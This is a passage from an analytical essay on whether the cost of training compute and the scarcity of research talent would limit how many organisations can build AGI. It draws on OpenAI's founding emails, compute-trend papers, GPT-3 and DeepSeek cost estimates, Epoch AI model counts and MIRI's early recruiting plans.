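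Karpathy argued that good ideas would not let a poorer laboratory compete, because a richer one could copy any published advance almost immediately and run it at a larger scale. He thought OpenAI might even be helping Google "for free" by publishing its work. He proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", and he saw no other way for it to reach sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade. Karpathy was recommending his own employer, but Musk forwarded his email to OpenAI and called it exactly right.

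Brockman disagreed about Tesla but agreed about the hardware. His plan for the next three years was for OpenAI to build custom AI chips, a massive data centre and the best software team, and to grow to 900 people by the end of 2020. He also told Musk that potential backers had a "very large appetite" for investing in OpenAI rather than donating to it. Musk left the board in February. That December, nine days after Altman told him OpenAI had enough money for about two years, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0 per cent. He wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because "this needs billions per year immediately or forget it".

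### A 300,000-fold rise

OpenAI had made a public case for the importance of compute in May 2018 with *AI and compute*, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems since 2012. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, the long-run trend for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold.

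The post's main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. The chart runs from AlexNet, an image classifier that Sutskever helped to build in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, while counting the operations directly gives 0.0054. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep.

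The choice of systems in "AI and Compute" matters more than the measurement error. "AI and Compute" selected results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the most compute-intensive projects rather than AI research as a whole. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. An appendix lists important results that needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That experiment used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. The paper came from Google, but many university laboratories could have afforded the experiment.

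A thousandfold rise in computation is almost exactly ten doublings, which would take about 34 months at 3.4 months each. The cost would depend on how quickly computation gets cheaper. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated the cost of the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment at roughly $10 million and wrote that the price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but tenfold every 12 years more recently.

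| Growth in the largest run | Time needed | Cost if prices fall tenfold in 4 years | Cost if prices fall tenfold in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10-fold | 11 months | $58 million | $83 million |
| 1,000-fold | 34 months | $2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 1,000,000-fold | 68 months | $390 billion | $3.4 trillion |

If the trend had continued, only a few dozen companies and states could have paid for the largest run by early 2021, and possibly none could have by early 2024. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. They noted that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". But a single experiment in the bottom row would cost between two fifths of that amount and more than three times that amount.

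Carey estimated how long the trend could continue before it became unaffordable. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, so he took that as the most a private organisation could spend on one experiment. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. For the United States government, he set the limit at 1 per cent of national output, or $200 billion, about the share spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that in 5 to 6 years. Specialised chips that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years. A small arithmetic error makes these periods 7 to 9 per cent too long. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first published, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

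Carey also linked the trend to the older brain-based estimates by converting the brain's estimated speed into training compute. If an AI learned as efficiently as a person, it would have to run for 18 years to reach an adult's abilities. At Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, that comes to about 660 petaflop/s-days, less than AlphaGo Zero had already used. At 10^18 operations per second, Carey's median estimate for simulating a brain, it comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the largest training runs would have reached around the end of 2021 if the trend had continued. By Carey's figures for cost and prices, that run would cost roughly $5 billion to $18 billion, a range that includes Sutskever's $10 billion. But the brain estimates Carey considered span more than eleven orders of magnitude, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

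Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised February 2019) that the same data could just as well be evidence against AGI arriving soon. If computing power had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised. And if the growth depended on budgets that couldn't keep rising, progress would probably slow down before long. He noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually take rapidly rising research spending as a sign of trouble.

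Garfinkel added that the data covered only the best-funded projects. The trend is clearly important if progress depends mainly on what the single richest team can do, but fairly uninformative if it depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher. The view that only a few projects could build advanced AI depends on the richest team mattering most, and Amodei and Hernandez had no data that could show this.

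By 2020 costs were well below the extrapolation. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas cited an estimate of $12 million for the compute used to train GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published that year, when the trend pointed to several hundred million. They also took seriously a possibility close to McCarthy's view, that one unexpected discovery could turn existing technology into AGI and cost almost nothing to implement, which would make a huge budget of little use. They thought such a cheap route to AGI would be surprising, because the most comparable projects, such as the atomic bomb and the Human Genome Project, had all needed large-scale engineering.

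### The capped-profit company

OpenAI had meanwhile reorganised in the belief that AGI would cost billions. Its leaders had already considered and dropped a for-profit company under Musk's control, a merger with Tesla and a sale of digital tokens. In March 2018 Altman was working on a different idea, in which four or five large companies would invest in return for a profit of up to 50 times their money.

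The final version was OpenAI LP, which OpenAI announced in March 2019 and called a "capped-profit" company. In a draft he sent Musk a few days earlier, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that it had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the original non-profit, whose board also controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

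In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI over several years, which showed that Karpathy had been wrong to see Tesla as the only way to get large-scale funding. The investment was still far less than Musk had said was necessary, and in 2020 Levin and Maas wrote that no AI laboratory had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding. They took this as evidence that nobody yet had a convincing plan for AGI, since five technology companies were each spending more than $10 billion a year on research and development and could have funded such a plan.

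## Whether a high cost keeps the number of builders small

If AGI costs billions of dollars, the only organisations able to build it are those with budgets large enough to pay for the training run. Their number on any given date is an upper limit on the number of builders, because they also need the right staff and must want to spend the money on AI. A high price keeps that limit low only while most organisations' budgets are below the price.

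A single figure such as Sutskever's $10 billion can't show whether cost keeps the number of builders small, because the price of the most advanced system rises while the price of matching an older one falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a training cost of at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, nearly a threefold rise each year. Older systems become cheaper to match because chips get cheaper and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

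AGI is a fixed target because it is defined by what people can do. The first project to reach it pays what frontier development costs that year, but the cost of reaching the same level keeps falling, so later projects pay less.

### What a $10 billion system costs two years later

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known recent estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues used the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place the models on one scale of capability. They then compared models that Meta had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, to estimate how much a model gains from compute alone. On average, multiplying the compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. The leading models were gaining another 0.297 units a year that extra compute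 didn't explain. To get that gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much compute.

Suppose the first AGI takes a $10 billion training run. If the price falls sixfold a year, the same capability costs about $1.7 billion after one year and $280 million after two. The number of organisations that can then afford it depends on how budgets are distributed. Very roughly, halving the minimum size doubles the number of companies that meet it. If AI budgets followed the same pattern and five organisations could pay at the start, about 30 could pay after one year and 180 after two.

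| Years after the first run | Price of the same capability | Organisations able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 5 |
| 1 | $1.7 billion | 30 |
| 2 | $280 million | 180 |
| 3 | $46 million | 1,080 |
| 4 | $7.7 million | 6,480 |

The last column is an illustration, and its exact numbers shouldn't be taken seriously. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the starting price. If the first run cost $60 billion, six times as much, each later price would be reached one year later, so the followers would be delayed by only a year.

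The sixfold annual rate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave rates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range that Ho and colleagues report runs from no fall to fiftyfold. After two years, the $10 billion system would still cost $625 million at the fourfold rate, but only $25 million at the twentyfold rate. These rates count operations rather than dollars, so they leave out falling chip prices. Machine learning chips have roughly doubled in performance per dollar every two years, which would reduce the $280 million implied by the sixfold rate to $140 million.

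In some recorded cases, dollar prices have fallen more slowly than in the table. The image classifier's drop from $1,000 to $5 was a little under fourfold a year. The company Mosaic said in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price, a drop of about threefold a year. At threefold, the $10 billion system costs $1.1 billion after two years and $120 million after four, so the slower rate does not change the conclusion.

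A better reason to doubt the table is that outsiders may not have the latest methods. Ho and colleagues measured progress among the leading models, whose developers know the newest techniques and increasingly keep them secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. After two years, a follower whose methods are a year out of date would have to pay $1.7 billion, while a company with the latest methods would pay $280 million. The price of entry therefore depends partly on research closure, a project's ability to keep its discoveries from getting out. If closure were complete, followers would have to find every improvement themselves, and their price could stay high for a long time.

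However, the estimate leaves out distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's output. A follower who can buy access to the leader's system may be able to train a model this way, which could be cheaper than starting from nothing.

### The leader moves as well

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling prices. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better system, including for the leader. In the example above, after two years the access effect lets an organisation with $280 million build what used to cost $10 billion, and the performance effect lets a leader who still spends $10 billion build what would have cost $360 billion at the start.

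Their illustration has three kinds of developer (a large investor, an ordinary company that uses some AI, and an individual) and an unnamed "Capability X". At first nobody can reach it. Then better chips and methods bring it within the budget of the large investor, later the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual can afford it, the large investor has moved on to much stronger systems. On this model, capabilities spread to more and more people while the same few developers keep discovering new ones.

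Pilz and colleagues first assumed fixed budgets and equal access to new methods, then dropped both assumptions. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others and have kept some discoveries to themselves, so in practice their advantage grows. However, an advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and no amount of money now buys a noticeable lead over a hobbyist. It is hard to say whether anything similar will happen with AGI. Followers could catch up if being somewhat smarter than people is enough for nearly every purpose, but they might never do so if much greater intelligence keeps bringing benefits.

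The leader's advantage also matters more in some activities than in others. A slightly faster trading program can take most of the profit, because its owner only has to beat the competition. But somebody who wants to make a biological weapon only needs a system that is good enough, even if others have better ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use stronger models to defend against weaker ones, for instance by finding software flaws first, though they doubt that this works everywhere. For example, even a very good model of proteins may fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

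The leading models have also been close to one another in capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, when the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. Several rich laboratories were therefore only a few months apart. A large budget seems to have helped a laboratory join the leading group without giving it much of a lead over the others.

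Followers don't always have to pay for training. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A rival or a state could also steal a model's parameters. Most people will buy access, which is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a report that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. These routes all add users, and published or stolen parameters also give people full control of a copy. They don't necessarily add builders, since someone who has a copy may be unable to make the next version.

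### Who reproduced GPT-3

GPT-3 is a useful test because enough time has passed to see who built similar models. Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight models like it in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and seven months later DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. The first equally good model that outsiders could download, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. Meta built it specifically to replicate GPT-3.

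| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including trials and early experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration | 92 days | 78 days |

These are Cottier's central estimates, and the figure for GPT-3's final run could be anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. By the central estimates, the price of the final run fell sevenfold in two years, well short of the 36-fold fall in the worked example. But OPT-175B is a poor measure of how cheap the job could have been, because Meta was copying a two-year-old design and so got little benefit from the better methods researchers had found since.

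The first two rows of the table show that, in both cases, the whole effort used about four times as much computing as the successful run. A follower who budgets for only one training run will therefore probably fail.

Cottier's evidence supports the distinction between first and later builders, but it also shows that something other than the price of computing, perhaps a lack of skill or interest, kept the number of builders well below the number who could pay. A great many companies and universities could have found $6 million in 2022. Until OPT-175B came out, most developers who had their own copy of a model like GPT-3 had built it through their own step-by-step research, and there were few of them. After that, developers usually used a model that another organisation had replicated and published.

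### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known low figure comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published the training cost of its V3 model in December 2024. Training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or a little under two months if all of them ran continuously. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best.

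The technical report states that the $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and treats the chips as rented, although DeepSeek had its own cluster, which would have cost far more to buy. If the ratio from GPT-3 and OPT-175B applied, the computing for the whole project would have cost about $22 million. That ratio comes from only two projects, and DeepSeek may have experimented much more, so the true figure could be much higher.

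Even so, the number helps estimate the cost of a follower's run. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in early 2023, so V3 cost roughly an eighteenth as much 21 months later. The cost fell about fivefold a year, for a model better than the original GPT-4. The two figures probably don't cover exactly the same things, and comparing two models proves little about a general rate. But the result is close to the sixfold estimate, and this comparison is in dollars.

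The report's figures can also be used to roughly estimate the cost of larger runs. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. With the same chips, rental price and efficiency, 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million and 10^26 about $170 million.

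### Counting projects and counting large models

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to list everyone working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) searched openly published information and found 45 active research and development projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Many of the added projects had existed in 2017 but the first survey had missed them, so the increase doesn't show how fast the number of projects grew. Because the second survey may also have missed projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues describe 72 as a lower bound.

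Dozens of projects were trying to build AGI at a time when, as Levin and Maas noted, no laboratory had secured billions of dollars a year. This refutes the idea that only a few would try. But it is weak evidence of how many could succeed, because the surveys included projects of every size, whether or not they could pay for a large training run.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, instead counts finished models. Its list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations has 33 entries, the newest from around the middle of 2025. To compile it, the researchers went through recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, then searched test leaderboards and popular downloads for models they might have missed. When a developer disclosed too little, the researchers often estimated compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when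 they tried it on models with known compute. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

The 33 models come from twelve developers. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the other two are the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 operations, in March 2023, so the count went from one developer to twelve in a little over two years. Twelve is still a small number, and the count is cumulative, so it includes Inflection, which stopped competing after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

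Counting the organisations that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations is a poor way to measure how many could reach a given capability. The count rises when chips get cheaper or budgets grow, but it misses better methods, which reach the same capability with fewer operations. DeepSeek isn't among the twelve because V3 used only about a third of 10^25 operations, yet V3 outperformed the original GPT-4, which used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The number of organisations able to train something as good as GPT-4 by the end of 2024 was therefore larger than the list suggests, although nobody has a reliable figure.

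By 2024, Epoch AI had found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-3, but only a few were at the frontier. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that, if trends continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If each developer had nearly three of them on average, as on the 10^25 list, the 30 models would come from about eleven organisations.

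### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Some leading models used less compute than outsiders supposed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. backslashN (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, says the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training.

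At DeepSeek's rates, the final run for such a model would cost less than $170 million. With the fourfold allowance for experiments, computing would cost less than about $700 million. Hundreds of companies could raise that much, but far fewer are training frontier models.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, wrote that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 operations. He had previously guessed that the company's mid-sized Opus 4 models took about as much computing as 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could supply, and cut that to 25,000 after Kaplan's article. In the same comment, he gave an example of how the price falls. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods found later in 2026 were three times as efficient, matching it would now take 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses,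 but they show how a follower that couldn't afford to match a model when it came out might be able to a year later.

Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for the low figures. Part of that progress comes from better reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

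Anthropic reached the frontier at this price with techniques it has mostly not published, which weakens the argument that computing costs keep rivals out and strengthens the argument that secret methods do. A rival with $700 million and the methods of 2024 could not expect the same result. If leaders are ahead mainly because of what they know, then the number of followers depends on how quickly others acquire that knowledge through publications, staff who change employers, or independent discovery.

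### Which versions of the assumption depend on price

A high cost can limit who builds AGI first without limiting who builds it later. This is a serious problem for the few-builders version, because a high cost supports only the weaker claim that few organisations will be able to build AGI in the first year or two. The full version requires something else to keep later builders out, such as permanently secret methods or a leader who stops them.

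The weaker claim is enough for the single-winner version if takeoff is fast. In the worked example, five organisations can afford the first run and thirty can afford it a year later. If takeoff lasts three months, the other twenty-five arrive long after it ends, so the high price limits the candidates to the original five. If it lasts five years, thousands of organisations could afford to enter before it ends, although the performance effect might still keep the original five ahead. This version doesn't depend on a high price, as Yudkowsky's basement story shows.

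The price matters to the few-controllers version mainly because a government that wants to control AGI has to find everyone building it, which gets much harder once thousands of organisations can build it for $8 million each. Anyone who expects state control to last therefore has to explain how it would survive the fall in price, or why the state would have finished its work before then.

The cost of building advanced AI doesn't determine whether having fewer builders is safer. But if high costs limit the number of builders for only a few years, people who want that number to stay small can't rely on the market to keep it small.

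## Scarce research talent as a barrier to entry

Many organisations could have paid for a model like GPT-3 in 2022 but did not build one, possibly because they had nobody who knew how. The belief that very few people could do the work is older than the worry about hardware. It can mean that employers want more qualified people than exist, or that a project can't hire or train enough people to build AGI. Only the second kind of shortage excludes a project. A thousand qualified people would be too few for an industry that wanted ten thousand, but they could still staff forty teams of 25, the size of GPT-3's core team.

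### The seed AI programmer

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) started from nearly the opposite view. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that begins less intelligent than people and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. He thought a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He therefore planned for volunteers to write the core software in the open, as they had with Linux, and for companies to build an industry on top of it, starting with an AI that helped programmers find bugs. His own institute would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff.

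Yudkowsky gave up this plan within a year. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the plan's first full version to 1 January 2000 and the decision to mark large parts of it obsolete to 1 September. Between those dates, he co-founded the Singularity Institute to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A private research team would design the seed AI, because he believed that he understood the problem better and that solving it might take fewer resources. He kept the open-source industry as a fallback in case he was wrong. He chose a small team based on a guess about the problem's difficulty, and he had no evidence about how many people could solve it.

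With so few places, each member had to be extraordinary. In *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, an essay from around 2002, Yudkowsky warned that even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough. Anyone below that level could donate money or try for one of a few lesser programming jobs. In April 2003, according to Timelines, he announced that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract them. The book became a long series of blog posts, which he finished in 2009. LessWrong, the forum that grew out of them, became one of the institute's main places to recruit.

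Others in Yudkowsky's circle also preferred small teams. Corwin (2005), in *Fwd*, reposted a remark on AI design that Michael Wilson had made on a mailing list for people who wanted to build seed AI. Wilson thought the theory was a job for one person and doubted that a large team of programmers would add much. When a LessWrong reader asked Yudkowsky why he didn't recruit from Google, Intel or DARPA, he answered that they were not nearly high-end enough and that he wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads. Another reader pointed out that Google was trying to hire much the same people and had far more money.

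The essay probably made the shortage worse. Several readers said it had put them off applying, and the institute knew of more than one brilliant person who had stayed away for fear of not being good enough. Yudkowsky had argued in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that "it's hard to distinguish the grades above your own". If so, applicants can't tell how far they fall short and recruiters can't reliably rank people more able than themselves, so any claim about how many people qualify is very hard to check.

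The institute's 2012 plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, set more explicit requirements for team members. They had to be good enough at mathematics to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as well as trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. The number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0", so the institute would have to find mathematicians and train them in the other qualities.

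A rough calculation explains the near-zero estimate. About 300 students a year win a medal at the olympiad. If one in five of them met each of the other five requirements, and the requirements were independent, one suitable person would appear about every ten years. But only mathematical ability and hard work matter much for building an AI. The institute wanted the other qualities mainly so that members would build it safely and would not leave for Google or a hedge fund with dangerous knowledge. A project without these concerns could choose from dozens of new medallists every year, and from equally able people who never entered.

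The institute's shortage was mostly of people it could trust with AGI. Yudkowsky insisted that building a safe AGI and building any AGI at all were entirely different problems. He expected the rival AGI projects of the time to fail because they didn't know which program to write, but a rival could solve that problem with one good idea. A shortage of trusted researchers therefore doesn't support the assumption that only a few projects could build advanced AI, and if anything it suggests that careless builders will outnumber careful ones.

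### OpenAI and the "top ~50"

In May 2015 Altman asked Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought they could get "many of the top ~50" to work on it, with pay like a start-up's. A month later he suggested starting with seven to ten people. He did not say how he had arrived at fifty or what set those people apart from other researchers.

By December the founders were in a bidding contest. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". The founders raised the team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers. Musk told the new staff that recruiting the best people was their most important consideration. He recommended seeking obviously brilliant people who hadn't yet finished a degree, because it was better for them to join before they made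 a breakthrough. His advice implied that the supply of talent was larger than a list of fifty established names.

Brockman's email to Musk of February 2016 gives an unusually detailed picture of the market.

| Person or group | Annual pay or offer |
|---|---|
| New OpenAI staff | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| OpenAI founding team | $275,000, plus stock in the start-up investor Y Combinator |
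| John Schulman, offer from DeepMind | $250,000 in total |
| People Apple was trying to hire | $550,000 in cash |
| Ian Goodfellow, at Google | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch, at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba, spoken offer from Facebook | About $1.25 million |

Brockman considered Goodfellow one of the two best scientists OpenAI didn't have. He worried that a flat salary would not be enough, and Musk told him to go higher, because without the world's best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". That same week, Sutskever explained the reasoning behind this view in an email to Musk, which OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas", and that powerful ideas came from top people. He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell yet.

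These figures are good evidence that talent was scarce, since a company does not offer a young researcher $1.25 million if it can easily find another. But they are also evidence that scarcity did not keep newcomers out. Schulman and Zaremba were already at OpenAI, and Zaremba had accepted a salary of less than a quarter of Facebook's offer, plus stock. OpenAI, a new charity, had hired people whom some of the richest companies in the world were trying to get, despite counteroffers from DeepMind.

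Hiring a researcher also did not keep that person from competitors for long. Goodfellow joined OpenAI in March 2016, and the charity paid him more than $800,000 for the rest of that year, according to tax filings the *New York Times* reported in 2018. He returned to Google after about a year. Tulloch, who had worried about the pay cut, stayed at Facebook.

### How many experts were there?

In October 2017 the *New York Times* reported that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. The figure came from Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI services to businesses without their own experts and so had some commercial interest in a shortage. Two months later the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent counted 300,000 "researchers and practitioners", about 100,000 of them students. In February 2018 Element AI published a new count of about 22,000,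 based on a LinkedIn search for people with a doctorate and relevant skills.

These counts differ because each used a different definition of an AI expert. The actual number of experts can't have doubled in four months, or risen thirtyfold in two and then fallen. The next table divides each count into teams of 25 to show how many projects it would allow.

| Who counts as an expert | People | Teams of 25 |
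|---|---|---|
| Altman's top researchers, 2015 | About 50 | 2 |
| People able to do serious AI research, 2017 | Under 10,000 | Under 400 |
| Holders of doctorates with AI skills on LinkedIn, 2018 | 22,000 | 880 |
| Researchers, practitioners and students, 2017 | 300,000 | 12,000 |

Altman's definition is the only one that gives a handful of projects, and it does so only if every member of a team must be one of the fifty. If each team needs just one such person to set its direction, those fifty people could lead fifty projects. The last column isn't a forecast, because experts aren't interchangeable and most of them never wanted to build AGI. But a shortage of people could keep the number of projects very small only if the work needed a much rarer ability than any published survey measured.

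The supply also grew. When Element AI repeated its LinkedIn search a year later, it found about 36,500 people, 66 per cent more than the first time. Some of the increase probably came from people adding a fashionable skill to their profiles. Still, high pay attracts students, and a doctorate takes only about five years, so a shortage of people with doctorates is unlikely to last for decades.

### Ideas, unwritten knowledge and practice with big clusters

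Whether scarce research talent keeps anyone out depends on what the few talented researchers have that others don't. In 2016, Sutskever said it was new ideas. These may come from very few people, but once somebody publishes an idea, far more people can use it than could have thought of it. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was built on it.

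In 2018, Karpathy warned that Google could copy OpenAI's published advances almost at once. His argument was about money, but it also weakens the claim that scarce talent is a barrier to entry. If a rival can copy an algorithm within months, hiring the inventor gives a laboratory a few months' lead and a better chance at the next idea.

His argument depends on publication, and the leading laboratories now publish much less. Secrecy doesn't always help for long, however, because once other researchers know that an approach works, they know where to look. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't disclose the training method. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a model with similar results, and described how it was trained.

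Much of the difficulty in training a large model comes from practical details that papers tend to leave out, such as how to clean the data, which settings to change as a model grows, and what to do when training suddenly goes wrong. People who have trained one before know these details and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some of it also gets written down. When Meta's team trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, it published a logbook of hardware failures and failed attempts. The team had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Newcomers who read the logbook will still have failures, but they will be better prepared for them.

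Running thousands of chips together is harder to learn from a document, because people learn it mainly by doing it. Few organisations have the chips, so the shortage of talent is partly a shortage of hardware. Even so, this knowledge spread quickly in 2017. An email Sutskever wrote that July, in OpenAI's collection, mentions a new Facebook paper on how to train an image classifier on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Nvidia, Microsoft and others later released free software for training language models across many chips, so a new team no longer had to write all of it.

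The same email suggests that OpenAI still saw talent as a constraint even as it paid more attention to hardware. Sutskever wrote that the laboratory was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas" and wanted to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He also described how Google had used about a hundred times more computing than usual to search for a good classifier design, a job that normally takes a lot of researchers' time. A rich laboratory can therefore partly replace talent with hardware, which a poor one can't afford to do.

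### Founders who left

Researchers who leave one laboratory to start another take ideas, unwritten knowledge and practical experience with them. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Former DeepMind staff started Inflection, former DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral, and Musk staffed xAI largely with people from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. All five companies are among the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Without such departures, the list would probably be much shorter.

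Companies can't do much to stop researchers from leaving for rivals. California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor. Such agreements can be binding in Britain, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some staff from working for rivals for up to a year. A year matters if takeoff is fast. Otherwise, it mostly delays the competition, and by less than the two years Meta took to publish a model equal to GPT-3.

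Investors also pay for reputation, which makes leaving easier for a few famous people. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and raised $1 billion for his new company, Safe Superintelligence, when it had about ten employees. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 before it had released a product. The scarcity of talent helped both of them enter, whereas an unknown team of equal ability would have found it much harder to raise the money. As a result, founders of new laboratories come disproportionately from the old ones.

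Founders who came from a handful of laboratories may still share methods, friends and assumptions about safety. Their companies could therefore be easier to influence than unrelated ones, but they are still separate projects.

### DeepSeek's staff and Meta's offers

DeepSeek is a good test of whether a project needs people from the leading laboratories. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers who worked on the company's papers. More than half had never left China for study or work, and only about a quarter had ever studied or worked at an American institution. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he hired mostly recent graduates and people a few years into their careers.

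DeepSeek got close to the frontier with few people who had worked at a leading American laboratory, which shows that such experience is not a requirement. Its researchers could read the published work of American laboratories and study the models Meta had released, which seems to have made up for much of the experience they lacked. DeepSeek's success doesn't show that every country could do the same, because China trains a very large number of engineers and the company could choose from the best of them.

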